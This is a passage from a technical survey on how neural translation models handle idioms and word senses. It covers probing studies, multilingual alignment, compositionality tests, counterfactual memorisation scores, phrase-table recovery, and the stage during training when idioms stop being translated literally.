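The 97.2% figure probably overstates how much information about word senses the encoder's hidden states contain. The German–English data consisted of 50,792 pairs of a noun in context and a candidate translation, drawn from only 7,359 sentences, or about seven pairs per sentence. Tang and colleagues selected the test pairs at random. Unless they kept the pairs from each sentence together, which they do not mention, the training data would have included nearly every test sentence with a different candidate. A classifier trained to match a particular hidden state with "line" could reject "snake" for the same state without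 any general ability to distinguish the two senses. This would not work with the input vectors, because they do not differ between sentences. Putting all the pairs from each sentence in either the training set or the test set would remove the doubt. Doing the same for each noun, as Dankers and colleagues did for idioms, would be better still. The steady rise from layer to layer is harder to explain in this way, since the states in every layer vary with the sentence.

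The translations themselves are also evidence, because the model usually picks the right sense of an ambiguous noun. In Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2018), *An Analysis of Attention Mechanisms*, an eight-layer transformer translated 82.26% of the ambiguous nouns correctly, or 85.51% after the researchers counted correct translations that their automatic check had missed.

Context could influence the translation of an ambiguous noun at two points. The encoder might already have combined it with the noun's hidden state, or the decoder might consult the surrounding words when translating the noun. Tang and colleagues expected the decoder to do this, and so to place less cross-attention on ambiguous nouns than on other nouns. Instead, the average weight on the source word was 0.74 for ambiguous nouns, compared with 0.69 for nouns in general and 0.57 for all words. They concluded that most disambiguation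 happens in the encoder rather than through cross-attention.

Attention weights alone can't establish this, since a small weight on the right context word might be enough to change the model's choice. Cross-attention in the last decoder layers also shifted somewhat towards related words elsewhere in the sentence. But the probe results are consistent with the attention weights. In the 2019 study, decoder states scored only slightly higher than encoder states, 98.3% against 97.2%, even though the decoder had received the correct beginning of the translation, which can also contain clues.

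Self-attention in the encoder behaved roughly as one would expect if it were gathering those clues. In the first layer, the largest attention weight was on the noun itself for 87% of the ambiguous nouns in the German–English data. From the second layer on, much more of the weight was on other words. Ambiguous nouns had less weight on themselves than other nouns did, and the rest was concentrated on fewer words.

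These findings show that the state of "bucket" in an encoder's top layer can reflect much more than the word itself, but they don't show that the encoder can handle an idiom. "Schlange" has two senses, each with its own translation, and context determines which one applies, whereas no sense of "bucket" alone would lead to "stierf" ("died").

### The same meaning in different languages

If hidden states reflected only meaning, a multilingual model would give "grandpa died" and "opa stierf" the same representation. In *Investigating Multilingual NMT Representations at Scale*, Kudugunta, Bapna and colleagues (2019) tested a large transformer trained on more than 25 billion sentence pairs to translate between English and 102 other languages. They took the same nearly 3,000 sentences in every language, averaged the hidden states over each sentence, and compared the languages with SVCCA, which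 discards the directions in which the states hardly vary and then applies the canonical correlation analysis described earlier.

When the model translated into English, its representations of the source languages became more similar from one encoder layer to the next. Related languages clustered together, and by the top of the encoder Serbian and Croatian practically coincided, although the Serbian text was in Cyrillic script and the Croatian in Latin. Even at the top, Kudugunta and colleagues judged the representations of different languages to be "far from perfectly aligned".

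For translation out of English, the input sentences were identical except for a token at the start that specified the target language. Yet the hidden states for the same sentence grew further apart through the encoder's layers, depending on the target language. The encoder's output thus reflects the target language as well as the meaning of the source.

SVCCA ignores any difference that a linear transformation can undo, so it does not measure whether sentences with the same meaning lie close together. *A Comprehensive Survey of Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2020) warns that plots showing translations of a sentence side by side reduce the vectors to two or three dimensions, which may give a false impression of how independent of language the representations are.

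Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, measured distances directly in a small version of NLLB-200, Meta's model for translating among 200 languages. The preprint covers 101 basic concepts, such as "water", "night" and "dog", in 135 languages. It describes the state of the word for concept c in language ℓ as a sum:

$$e_{c,\ell}=\bar e+\mu_c+\ell+\epsilon_{c,\ell}$$

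The first term is the average of all the states, μ_c is what the words for the concept share across languages, ℓ is what all the words of a language share, and ε is the remainder. If ε were always zero, every language would have the same arrangement of concepts, only shifted. The shift from the state of "water" to that of the French "eau" would then be the same as the shift from "dog" to "chien".

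For words without any context, the concept accounted for 44.7% of the variation, the language for 25.7% and the remainder for 29.6%. Mathewson divided the average distance between different concepts by the average distance between words for the same concept in different languages. The ratio was only 1.15, compared with 1.01 when the concept labels were shuffled, so words with the same meaning were only slightly closer together than words with different meanings. Subtracting each language's average raised the ratio to 2.46, and to 2.60 for pairs of languages with different scripts. This suggests that much of the distance between words with the same meaning is a constant offset for each language.

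Shared spelling can't explain the result across scripts, and among 92 languages in Latin script it explained about 1% of the differences in how well concepts aligned. The core concepts aligned better than a second set of concrete nouns, which Mathewson attributes to the tokeniser splitting their words into fewer tokens, an average of 1.73 against 2.21.

Alignment also increased through most of the encoder's twelve layers. The average cosine similarity between words for the same concept rose from 0.35 in the first layer to 0.86 in the eleventh, then fell to 0.80 in the last. For this measurement, Mathewson inserted the foreign words into an English sentence, "I saw a … near the river". Self-attention mixes that context into every word's representation, so some of the increase may come from the shared sentence.

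Single words are also the easiest case. Placing "bucket" next to Dutch "emmer" is enough for a word-for-word translation, but it doesn't show whether the encoder places "kicked the bucket" near "stierf" ("died"). Even among single words, alignment was poor for "lie" and "bark", which have several unrelated meanings in English.

### Is the state of a phrase a function of its parts?

None of these experiments tests composition itself. A probe may find the right tag for every word in "kicked the bucket" whether or not the network has stored the phrase as a unit. Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, instead tried to predict the vector for a whole phrase from the vectors for its two parts. They used BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2, which are language models, not translation models.

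They took 823,000 phrases from a corpus with syntactic annotation, ran each phrase and each of its parts through the model separately, and compared several ways of combining the parts. The best in most cases was an affine function, a weighted sum plus a constant vector:

$$r(\text{kicked the bucket})\approx\alpha_1\,r(\text{kicked})+\alpha_2\,r(\text{the bucket})+\beta$$

Here r is the vector from the model's last layer, and α₁, α₂ and β are learned values shared by all phrases. The right-hand part generally had the larger weight: in BERT, 20 against 12 for the left. Raw similarity between the prediction and the true vector was very high, but the vectors in these models lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated phrases look similar. Liu and Neubig therefore also measured the distance from each prediction to the vector of a random phrase. The affine function still did best in most cases.

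If the models composed ordinary phrases and stored idioms whole, the function should predict the vectors of idioms less accurately. To test this, Liu and Neubig matched each idiom with phrases of the same grammatical structure and similar frequency. For example, they paired "sail under false colors" with "distribute among poor parishioners". Three annotators rated 1,001 phrases from 1 (not compositional) to 3 (fully compositional). Their ratings mostly did not correlate with how well the function predicted a phrase's vector.

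Liu and Neubig take this as a sign that the models may not properly distinguish compositional phrases from the rest. That would be consistent with a network that composes nearly everything, including idioms. But the test may be too crude to detect the difference. The formal definition of compositionality allows each syntactic rule its own operation for combining meanings, whereas Liu and Neubig fitted one function to every kind of phrase. One of their two ways of extracting vectors gave low scores to phrases made of just an article and a noun, which hardly anyone would call idiomatic. A poor fit can therefore mean that the model combines the words by a different rule rather than storing the phrase.

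The phrases also appeared without surrounding sentences, so no context favoured the figurative reading of an idiom. Researchers could fit a separate function of the same kind to an NMT encoder for each syntactic pattern, then compare figurative and literal uses of the same words in full sentences. If the predictions failed only for the figurative uses, neither syntax nor word choice could explain the failure.

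## Which training examples does a translation model memorise?

Researchers can also look for stored phrases by measuring how much a model gains from training on a particular sentence pair. In *Memorisation Cartography*, Dankers and colleagues did this for five million pairs. In a 2025 thesis, Dankers used these scores to examine sentences that contain proverbs, idioms and compounds.

### Scoring five million sentence pairs

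Dankers and colleagues estimated what a model gains from a sentence pair by comparing models trained with and without it. Retraining separately for every pair would have taken millions of runs, so they trained 40 models for each language pair, each on a random half of one million sentence pairs. Any given sentence pair was therefore in the training data for about 20 models and left out for the other 20 or so.

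The models were standard six-layer transformers that translated from English into German, Dutch, French, Spanish or Italian. All five datasets contained the same million English sentences, taken from OPUS, a public collection of translated texts. The researchers filtered out pairs that looked mismatched, for example because one side was much longer than the other. They trained each model on its data 100 times, more than it needed to translate well, in order to study memorisation.

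To score a pair, the researchers gave a model the source sentence x and checked how much probability it assigned to each token of the recorded translation y, given the correct tokens before it. They combined the m probabilities with a geometric mean:

$$\mathrm{LL}(x,y,\theta)=\left(\prod_{t=1}^{m}P(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x,\theta)\right)^{1/m}$$

Here θ stands for the parameters of one model. If a translation has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the product is 0.36 and the score is its square root, 0.6. Without the root, long translations would score low even when each token is likely. Ten tokens with probability 0.9 each have a product of only 0.35, but their geometric mean is 0.9.

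Let Θ_in be the models that trained on the pair and Θ_out the models that did not. The three scores are then

$$\mathrm{TM}=\frac{1}{|\Theta_{\text{in}}|}\sum_{\theta\in\Theta_{\text{in}}}\mathrm{LL}(x,y,\theta),\qquad \mathrm{GS}=\frac{1}{|\Theta_{\text{out}}|}\sum_{\theta\in\Theta_{\text{out}}}\mathrm{LL}(x,y,\theta),\qquad \mathrm{CM}=\mathrm{TM}-\mathrm{GS}$$

TM stands for training memorisation, GS for generalisation score and CM for counterfactual memorisation. The researchers computed CM from 20 of the models and again from the other 20. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.94, so chance differences between models have little effect on CM.

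Dankers points out that CM measures how likely a given architecture and training procedure are to memorise a pair, not what any single model has memorised. The definition in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) makes this explicit by averaging over random subsets of the data and over the randomness of training. The method still requires a lot of computation. Training the 200 models took about 1,200 hours of GPU time, and for a much larger English–German dataset, Dankers and Raunak (2025) used only ten models in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*.

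Plotting TM on the horizontal axis and GS on the vertical one gives the memorisation map. Pairs on the diagonal are equally predictable whether or not the model trained on them, and CM grows towards the bottom right corner. Three English–Dutch pairs from the thesis illustrate different parts of it:

| English source | Dutch target, translated back into English | TM | GS | CM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
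| It is difficult to negotiate with people who CONFUSE AUSTRIA WITH AUSTRALIA. | Working with people who confuse Austria with Australia is difficult. | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Leave a few empty rows and columns on either side of the values. | Leave some rows and columns empty on both sides of the values. | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| The last 2 years of my life has been one big lie. | The past two years of my life have been a big life. | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

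In the first pair, the translator replaced "negotiating" with "working together", changed the word order and dropped the capitals. A translator might make any of these changes, but a model has no way of predicting this combination, and models not trained on the pair gave it almost no probability. Models trained on it scored 0.72, so nearly all of that score comes from memorisation.

The second translation follows the English almost word for word. Models that weren't trained on it scored 0.55, and training on it raised the score by 0.30.

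The third is a mistranslation, with "leven" ("life") where the Dutch for "lie" should be. Even models trained on this pair 100 times gave it a low score. Its CM is the lowest of the three only because the models failed to learn it. Pairs that are easy without memorisation also have a low CM, so only TM and GS distinguish the two cases.

### What memorised pairs have in common

Dankers and colleagues computed 28 simple features of each pair, such as its length and the frequency of its words, and correlated them with the scores across all five languages. These are some of the rank correlations:

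| Feature | TM | GS | CM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the rarest source word | −0.16 | 0.17 | −0.51 |
| Frequency of the rarest target word | 0.02 | 0.29 | −0.46 |
| How finely the tokeniser splits the source words | 0.13 | −0.15 | 0.40 |
| Source length in tokens | 0.03 | −0.07 | 0.30 |
| Number of times the target occurs in the data | 0.15 | 0.22 | −0.15 |
| Share of target words without a counterpart in the source | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0.10 |
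| Distance between the source and the target translated back into English | −0.49 | −0.56 | 0.25 |

Rare words are the best predictor of CM. The frequency of the rarest target word correlates with GS but hardly at all with TM. A model can learn to produce a rare word in a sentence it trains on, but it is much less likely to predict that word in a sentence it has not seen. Words split into many pieces show a similar pattern because the tokeniser splits rare words.

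The last two rows measure how freely the translator worked. The models predicted free translations badly even after training on them, so TM and GS are both low and CM, the difference between them, is modest. CM was usually highest for pairs with some overlap between source and target, rather than very little. In an extreme case of low overlap, the data pairs "She just lost her father" with German "Habe ein wenig Mitgefühl" ("Have a little compassion"). Dankers and colleagues suggest that the models do not memorise much of the worst text from the web, which may be one reason why developers can train good systems on such noisy data.

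The researchers also labelled 250 English–Dutch pairs by hand. Word-for-word translations were mostly near the top right of the map, where both TM and GS are high. Paraphrases and inaccurate translations had lower scores, and the map hardly separated the two groups. This matters for idioms because a good translation of an idiom is often a paraphrase. Models memorised translations that leave something out more easily than ones that add something. One Dutch translation reduced "had our little adventure up in Alaska" to being in Alaska, and its TM was 0.80. Another added "evenzo" ("likewise") to a sentence about periods in human history, and its TM was 0.45. A plausible explanation is that an added word can't be predicted from the source, whereas the words that remain after an omission still have counterparts there.

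A small neural network given only the 28 features predicted the three scores with correlations of around 0.7. The researchers trained it on the German data and it worked about as well for the other four languages, so what makes a pair hard or easy to memorise seems to be much the same in all five. However, all five are Indo-European languages of western Europe, and features such as word overlap would mean little for a language in another script.

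The scores depend on the setup. In a noisier sample of OPUS, many more English–Dutch pairs had a CM close to 1, although 95% of the correlations with features kept the same sign. The researchers also replaced token probabilities with the BLEU scores of the models' own translations. Examples kept similar rankings on TM and GS (correlations of 0.89 and 0.80 with the original scores), but the correlation for CM was only 0.54. Findings about CM alone therefore deserve more caution than findings about the other two.

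Work on language models also links rare words to memorisation. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth et al., 2024) studied text that language models reproduce verbatim, and separated passages that occur many times in the data or follow a template from passages that do neither. Rare tokens predicted the second group, which Dankers considers the most similar to translation pairs with a high CM.

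### The same sentence in five languages

The five datasets share the same English sentences, so Dankers could check whether models memorise the same sentences when translating into different languages. They did only partly, with correlations between pairs of target languages ranging from 0.39 to 0.45 for TM, from 0.45 to 0.53 for GS and from 0.58 to 0.66 for CM. CM scores correlated more strongly between closely related target languages.

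The differences often come from how the sentence was translated. The French translation of "Is this a hunting game?" is literal, and models could predict it without having seen it. The Dutch translation is just "Is dit een spelletje?" ("Is this a game?"), which models could predict only if it was in their training data. "It's a long story" has a literal translation in Dutch, but models had trouble learning the Italian version, which means that it would take too long to explain, even when it was in their training data. Because each score applies to a sentence paired with a particular translation, it makes little sense to call an English sentence or idiom memorable in itself.

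### Do memorised examples make a model better?

Vitaly Feldman proposed in 2020 that memorising some training examples can be necessary for a model to do well on new data, although a model that only memorises will fail. Natural data contains many rare kinds of example, and a training set may contain just one of each. If the model memorises that one, it can handle similar examples later. Some odd examples are errors, but the model cannot distinguish these from rare cases, so memorising both gives the best results as long as there are not too many errors.

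Feldman and Zhang expressed the idea with a measure of influence. For a training example i, a test example j and a performance measure M,

$$\mathrm{infl}(i,j)=M(j;\,D)-M(j;\,D\setminus i)$$

where the first term is performance on j after training on the whole dataset D and the second is performance after training without i. If j is the same example as i, this is counterfactual memorisation. On images, they found that removing examples with high CM did more harm than removing random ones.

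Dankers and colleagues tested this for English–Dutch translation, and Dankers later extended the experiment in a thesis. They chose 55 points on the map and collected the pairs nearest to each, up to 750,000 source tokens. For each set, they trained three models on all the other pairs and, in the thesis, another three on that set alone. They then measured BLEU, COMET and the probability of the correct translation on a separate test set. They also measured how easily inserting a random token into the source made the models hallucinate.

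Pairs with high CM were generally the most useful, whether the researchers tested them by removing them from the training data or by training on them alone. Pairs near the diagonal were the least useful. BLEU varied by less than a point when the researchers removed a region, which is not surprising because most of the million pairs remained. Models trained on a single region differed much more, but all were poor, with BLEU scores of about 10 at best.

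The least useful region for training also depended on the measure. It was the bottom left for BLEU, where models could hardly learn the translations, and the top right for the probability of the correct translation, where models could predict the translations without training on them. CM is near zero in both regions.

It is not clear that Feldman's explanation accounts for the benefit. A direct test would have to show that a memorised pair helps with particular test sentences that resemble it, but this experiment compared only average performance. Dankers offers two other explanations. Pairs with high CM repeat each other less, so the same number of tokens contains more distinct three-word sequences. Models trained without these pairs also gave even lower probabilities to words that were already unlikely. Training on the pairs may therefore keep some probability on unusual words in general,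 even in sentences that don't resemble them.

As a practical test, the researchers predicted CM for 30 million new pairs from their surface features and trained models on a million pairs with high predicted scores. These models were about as good as those trained on a random million, or slightly better, and the largest relative gain was in resistance to hallucination. However, inserting a token into the source sentence of a training pair was more likely to make a model hallucinate if that pair had high CM.

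### Proverbs, idioms and compounds

If a model memorises whatever it cannot compose, sentences with formulaic phrases ought to stand out on the map. Dankers searched the million English sentences for four kinds of phrase: non-compositional compounds such as "elbow room", which can mean freedom; compositional compounds such as "mailing list"; idioms; and proverbs. The compounds came from an existing list of 223, the idioms from the *Oxford Dictionary of English* and the proverbs from Wikipedia. For each group, she selected control sentences whose source and target had the same number of words as those in the group.

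Phrases such as "elbow room" can also be literal, so Dankers used the LLM GPT-4o to classify each idiom or non-compositional compound as figurative or literal in its sentence, and also analysed the figurative ones separately.

| Phrases | Matching sentences | Labelled figurative | TM and GS compared with controls | CM compared with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proverbs | 293 | not labelled | lower | does not stand out |
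| Idioms | 7,078 | 68% | lower | does not stand out |
| Non-compositional compounds | 1,002 | 28% | lower | higher |
| Compositional compounds | 4,154 | not labelled | no significant difference | no significant difference |

The average differences were small, less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, but consistent. For the first three groups, they were statistically significant in 26 of the 30 comparisons (three kinds of phrase, five languages, two scores). The differences were larger for sentences that GPT-4o labelled figurative.

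Dankers concludes that models memorise formulaic phrases less, although these are the phrases they most need to memorise. After training on a sentence with an idiom, models give its recorded translation a lower probability than they give the translation of another sentence of the same length. This does not necessarily mean that training on the sentence raises the probability less. If a control sentence had a TM of 0.70 and a GS of 0.50, and a sentence with an idiom had 0.66 and 0.46, both would have a CM of 0.20. The results for idioms and proverbs were roughly like this. Their TM and GS were both lower than those of the controls, but by the counterfactual measure, models memorised them about as much.

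Non-compositional compounds differ in that GS falls further than TM. The sentences containing them have more words that the tokeniser splits into many pieces, which is associated with high CM across the whole dataset. The result may therefore reflect rare words more than figurative meaning.

Proverbs and idioms differed most from the controls in features that indicate free translation, such as source words without a counterpart. For Dutch, Dankers labelled the usual translation of each proverb and compound, and of 200 idioms, as word-for-word or paraphrased. "Biological clock" has a literal equivalent in Dutch, while "sitting duck" needs a paraphrase. Within each kind of phrase, the paraphrased ones had the lowest TM and GS, and the gap was widest for proverbs, which take up more of the sentence. So sentences containing these phrases seem to have low scores largely for the same reason as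 other freely translated sentences.

The whole-sentence score is also a poor measure of how well the model predicts the phrase itself. Suppose a translation has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, and two of them translate the idiom. If the probability of each of those two drops to 0.2, the sentence's score only falls from 0.80 to 0.70. A small difference in score between groups could therefore reflect a large difference in how well the model predicts the idiom, or come entirely from other words in the sentence.

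The controls do not rule out the second possibility, since Dankers matched them only for length, not for word frequency or type of text. The compositional compounds are some reassurance, because she selected them in a similar way and they did not differ from their controls. But "mailing list" probably occurs in drier prose than most idioms do, and translators may treat such prose more literally throughout. The labels are also uncertain, because nobody checked how accurate GPT-4o's were and Dankers labelled the Dutch translations alone. She calls the experiments preliminary and recommends repeating them with several annotators.

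A phrase may also look badly memorised because it has several good translations. If a model has learnt three Dutch translations of "out of the blue", it must divide its probability among them, leaving less for the one in the data. Dankers checked this by scoring the translations that the 40 English–Dutch models produced with COMET, which is supposed to recognise correct paraphrases. TM and GS were again lower for formulaic phrases than for controls, so competing paraphrases do not explain the main result. But CM was now slightly higher than in the controls for all the formulaic groups. The finding that only compounds stand out on CM is therefore less secure than the finding that all three groups have low TM and GS.

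A low score also isn't always a failure, because some of the Dutch targets are bad translations. One target for "tomorrow is another day" is "het morgen is een andere dag", which is ungrammatical, and Dankers suspects that the corpus contains machine-translated text from the web. A model that memorised this target perfectly would have a high TM but translate the proverb incorrectly.

### Recovering a phrase table from a network

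In *Assessing the Bilingual Knowledge Learned by Neural Machine Translation Models*, He, Wang and colleagues (2020) built a phrase table like those used in statistical systems to try to list the phrases a model has stored. These phrases can't be identified from scores for whole sentences.

They took a trained model and went through its training data one target token at a time, always giving the model the source and the correct preceding tokens. For each token y_j they recorded whether it was the model's first choice:

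$$m_j=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y_j=\arg\max_{y}P(y\mid y_1,\dots,y_{j-1},x)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

They masked every token with m_j = 0, ran the standard program for extracting phrases from aligned sentences, and discarded every phrase pair that contained a masked token. Suppose the training data translates "Grandpa kicked the bucket" as "opa stierf". The pair "kicked the bucket" and "stierf" can enter the table if the model's first choice after "opa" is "stierf" ("died"), but not if it is "schopte" ("kicked").

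For an English–German transformer, the resulting table had 9.0 million phrase pairs, compared with 17.5 million in the full table, which He and colleagues extracted from the same data without masking. Both figures exclude pairs that occur only once. With those included, the model's table had 22.8% as many pairs as the full one. He and colleagues then put each table into a statistical translation system and left its other components unchanged. The smaller table gave a BLEU score of 17.90 and the full one 17.91. The 8.5 million pairs that the model had not recovered gave only 4.50 by themselves.

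The model had thus kept almost everything useful to the statistical system. Of the missing pairs, 78.2% had a source phrase that was still in the table with another translation, usually a more probable one. He and colleagues describe this as distilling the data by discarding low-quality pairs. This could be a drawback for idioms, because the figurative translation of a phrase may well be the less common one, but they did not examine idioms separately.

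Three models with different random starting values shared more than 85% of their phrase pairs, so the table is not specific to one training run. He and colleagues also report that the table grew as the model's BLEU score improved during training, with a correlation of 0.975. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any two things that improve during training will correlate strongly.

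The entries that He and colleagues call "memorized" phrase pairs do not show that the phrases had to be stored as units, and the same is true of the tables of older systems. One of their examples pairs "I do hope that" with "hoffe ich, dass", which a model could easily put together from its parts. The model had also trained on every sentence used in the test, so it may have remembered the sentence and not the phrase. Researchers could avoid both problems by using the 40 models behind the memorisation map, applying the mask to sentences that a model had not trained on and looking only at figurative idioms. If "stierf" was still the first choice in new sentences about grandpa and the bucket, the model must have learnt it from other sentences.

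The table also fails to explain why larger models translate better. He and colleagues compared transformers with 38, 98 and 284 million parameters:

| Parameters | BLEU of the neural model | Phrase pairs recovered | BLEU of the statistical system with that table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 million | 25.45 | 7.7 million | 17.35 |
| 98 million | 27.11 | 9.0 million | 17.90 |
| 284 million | 28.40 | 9.2 million | 17.89 |

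Between the second and third models, translation quality rose by 1.3 points while the phrase table hardly changed. He and colleagues suspect that the largest model is better at combining phrases rather than storing them. Their method cannot test this, because a phrase table contains no rules for combining its entries.

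## When in training does the model learn rules, and when exceptions?

In the models researchers have studied, word-for-word translation comes first, and correct translations of idioms such as "kicked the bucket" come later. Researchers see this by saving copies of a model at intervals during training and comparing how these checkpoints translate the same sentences. Models are still learning idioms when the usual quality scores have almost stopped rising.

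### From frequent words to word order

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2021), in *Language Modeling, Lexical Translation, Reordering*, asked when a single network learns fluency, word translation and word order, which statistical systems handled in separate components. They trained transformers on two thirds of each of two datasets, 5.8 million English–German and 2.5 million English–Russian sentence pairs, and kept the rest for analysis.

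Fluency was measured with simple language models built from the target side of the training data. Each predicts a word from a fixed number of preceding words, between one and four, so it gives high scores to common word sequences. In its first 500 training steps, the English–Russian transformer produced only the ten most frequent tokens. Its fluency scores then rose well above those of human translations, because it was stringing together very common sequences. Between steps 1,000 and 2,000, the language model that looks at pairs of words gave higher scores than the one that looks at five words at a time, because adjacent words went together but longer stretches often did not.

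Voita (2021), in *NMT Training through the Lens of SMT*, follows the German translation of "six months of construction works, that's brutal" through this period. The model first repeats the most frequent token, then a frequent pair, then a sequence of three, and then combines common phrases. Words related to the source appear only after that.

The source contribution, which measures how much a prediction depends on the source sentence, changes at the same time. *Neural Machine Translation Inside Out* reports that it falls at the beginning of training, when the model relies increasingly on the target words it has already produced, and then rises quickly, as does translation quality.

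Voita and her co-authors measured quality with BLEU and with token accuracy, which is how often the model's top prediction for the next token was correct. Both were already good after 20,000 steps, a quarter of the training run. Accuracy soon reached its final level for frequent tokens but took longer for rare ones. Between steps 40,000 and 80,000, BLEU rose by only 0.4 points.

Word order was still changing, however. The researchers aligned the held-out sentences with their translations and measured how far the order of the words departed from the source. One of their measures, the Kendall tau distance, counts how many swaps of neighbouring words it takes to turn one order into the other. For n words, it is

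$$d=\frac{\text{number of swaps}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

The German for "I have read the book" is "ich habe das Buch gelesen", with "read" at the end. Moving "read" there takes two swaps out of a possible ten, so the distance is 0.2. The other measure, the fuzzy reordering score, counts the chunks that stay together (here "I have", "the book" and "read") and ignores how far they move.

Early in training, the translations mostly kept the word order of the source. One early Russian translation of "axis configuration" left out "configuration", which Voita and colleagues attribute to the model's inability to reorder the phrase as Russian requires. In the second half of training, BLEU hardly moved and then levelled off, but the fuzzy reordering score kept changing, by half as much as in the preceding stage.

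The researchers found the same order of learning in a recurrent encoder-decoder and in a decoder without an encoder, which they trained on source and target sentences joined into one text. The late changes also affected how useful the model's translations were as training data. A simpler model, which produces all its words at once, scored more than one BLEU point higher when trained on translations from an earlier checkpoint instead of the final one.

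These measurements are averages over whole texts. A translation can follow the source's word order and still contain a stored phrase. Putting a German participle at the end of the clause is also a rule, even if the model learns it late. To see when models learn exceptions, researchers have to look at idioms separately.

### Testing composition in ordinary language

Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes (2021), in *The Paradox of the Compositionality of Natural Language*, tested rules and exceptions in the same models. They trained five English–Dutch transformers on each of three datasets, called small, medium and full, which contained about 1.1 million, 8.6 million and 69 million sentence pairs. The pairs came from OPUS, the public collection also used for the memorisation map. The models' BLEU scores on separate test sentences averaged 20.6 for small, 24.4 for medium and 25.8 for full.

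Most earlier tests of composition used small artificial languages. In one test, a network learns to carry out commands such as "walk twice after jump thrice", and researchers keep certain combinations out of the training data to see whether the network can handle them later. Every command has exactly one correct response, so the researchers can count the right answers. This does not work for translation, because a sentence can have many correct translations.

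Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes therefore measured consistency instead of correctness. A phrase should keep its translation when a change elsewhere in the text does not affect its meaning. They used three kinds of test sentence. Synthetic sentences, such as "The poet criticises the king", came from ten simple templates. Semi-natural sentences combined a template with a longer phrase from OPUS, and natural sentences came directly from OPUS.

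### Changing one part of a sentence

The systematicity test checks whether a model translates part of a sentence the same way when another part changes. In one version, the researchers replaced a noun, for example turning "The girl sees that the men cry" into "The girl sees that the aunts cry". They counted the two translations as consistent if only one word differed, ignoring differences between the Dutch articles "de" and "het".

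In the other version, the researchers joined two sentences with "and" and changed only the first. The model might translate "The girl sees that the men cry, and the poet criticises the king" and then the same text with "aunts" in place of "men". They also tried replacing the whole first sentence, for instance with "The painter avoids the mayor". In each case, the translation of "the poet criticises the king" had to stay exactly the same.

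The substitutivity test replaces a word with a synonym, which should not change the translation. Dankers and her co-authors used 20 pairs of British and American terms. Some differ only in spelling, such as "doughnut" and "donut", and others are different words, such as "aubergine" and "eggplant". The table shows how often the translations were consistent.

| Change in the source | Test sentences | Small | Medium | Full |
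|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun in the subject | synthetic | 73% | 84% | 84% |
| Noun in the subject | semi-natural | 63% | 66% | 64% |
| Noun after the verb | synthetic | 76% | 87% | 88% |
| One noun in the preceding sentence | synthetic | 81% | 90% | 92% |
| One noun in the preceding sentence | natural | 58% | 67% | 72% |
| Whole preceding sentence | synthetic | 53% | 76% | 82% |
| Whole preceding sentence | natural | 25% | 39% | 47% |
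| Synonym | synthetic | 49% | 67% | 76% |
| Synonym | natural | 37% | 52% | 63% |

Even with the full dataset, replacing the preceding sentence changed the translation of a natural sentence more than half the time. Part of the gap between synthetic and natural sentences may be due to length, because a translation counts as inconsistent if even one word changes. Synthetic sentences average nine tokens, compared with 16 for sentences in OPUS. If each token independently had a 97% chance of staying the same, 76% of nine-token sentences would remain unchanged, but only 61% of those with 16. Length cannot explain why a translation changes at all. The edit to the source must have caused the change, because the models used beam search, which always gives the same output for the same input.

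In the synonym test, replacing a word with its synonym often changed how the models translated other words. With the full dataset, the models translated the two synonyms the same way in 85% of natural sentences but the whole sentence the same way in only 63%, so in 22% of sentences the synonym's translation stayed the same while something else changed. Averaged over the three datasets, "doughnut" and "donut" received the same translation in 73% of natural sentences, and the whole sentence stayed the same in 53%. For the synthetic sentence "The child admires the king that eats the doughnut", the Dutch translation occasionally had the king eating an "ezel", which means "donkey".

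The models were least consistent on rare words. "Flautist" and "flutist" each occur only about a hundred times in the full dataset, and the models translated them the same way in 11% of natural sentences. All the models could translate nearly every synonym correctly in some context, but those trained on the small dataset never correctly translated "flautist" or "ladybug".

### Twenty idioms during training

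To study exceptions, the researchers chose 20 English idioms that occur at least 200 times in OPUS and usually have a non-literal translation there. For each idiom, they picked a keyword whose literal translation would suggest that the model had translated word for word. A model that translates "by heart" with "hart" ("heart") has probably not treated it as an idiom, since the Dutch expression is "uit het hoofd" ("from the head"). They call this overgeneralisation, because the model applies the general rule to an exception. They measured it at ten checkpoints between the start of training and shortly before the models converged.

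At the beginning of training, a model cannot translate "in the short run" into good Dutch as "op korte termijn" ("in the short term"), nor can it translate any other phrase. In the first epoch, or pass through the training data, models trained on the small and medium datasets repeated words like "de" ("the"). A little later, they produced simple sentences that mistranslated idioms or left them out. Dankers gives the example of a model trained on the medium dataset, which in its sixth epoch translated "Once in a while, a student surprises you" as "Als je een student bent" ("If you are a student"), omitting "once in a while".

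The literal phase follows. In its second epoch, a model trained on the full dataset translated "In the short run, it clearly must be" as "In de korte loop moet het duidelijk zijn". "Loop" translates "run" as a kind of walking, so the phrase makes no sense in Dutch. The model had learnt the words' ordinary translations and used them where they don't work.

With more training, models learn idiomatic translations and translate idioms literally less often. A model that has learned "in the short run", for example, would translate it into Dutch as "op korte termijn" instead of the literal "in de korte loop". In all three datasets and all three kinds of sentence, literal translations of idioms rose to a peak and then declined. Dankers and her co-authors compare this with research on the English past tense, where learners apply the regular ending to irregular verbs.

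During the literal phase, how often the model translates an idiom literally depends on the idiom and its context. The table gives the highest rate at any checkpoint for three of the idioms.

| Idiom | Test sentences | Small | Medium | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in the short run | synthetic | 72% | 55% | 38% |
| in the short run | natural | 29% | 33% | 19% |
| by heart | synthetic | 100% | 100% | 100% |
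| by heart | natural | 88% | 90% | 90% |
| come to terms with | synthetic | 1% | 22% | 24% |
| come to terms with | natural | 14% | 22% | 11% |

In natural sentences, the model never translated "in the short run" literally in more than a third of cases, but it translated almost every "by heart" literally at some point. The true peak rates of literal translation may have been higher, because there were only ten checkpoints.

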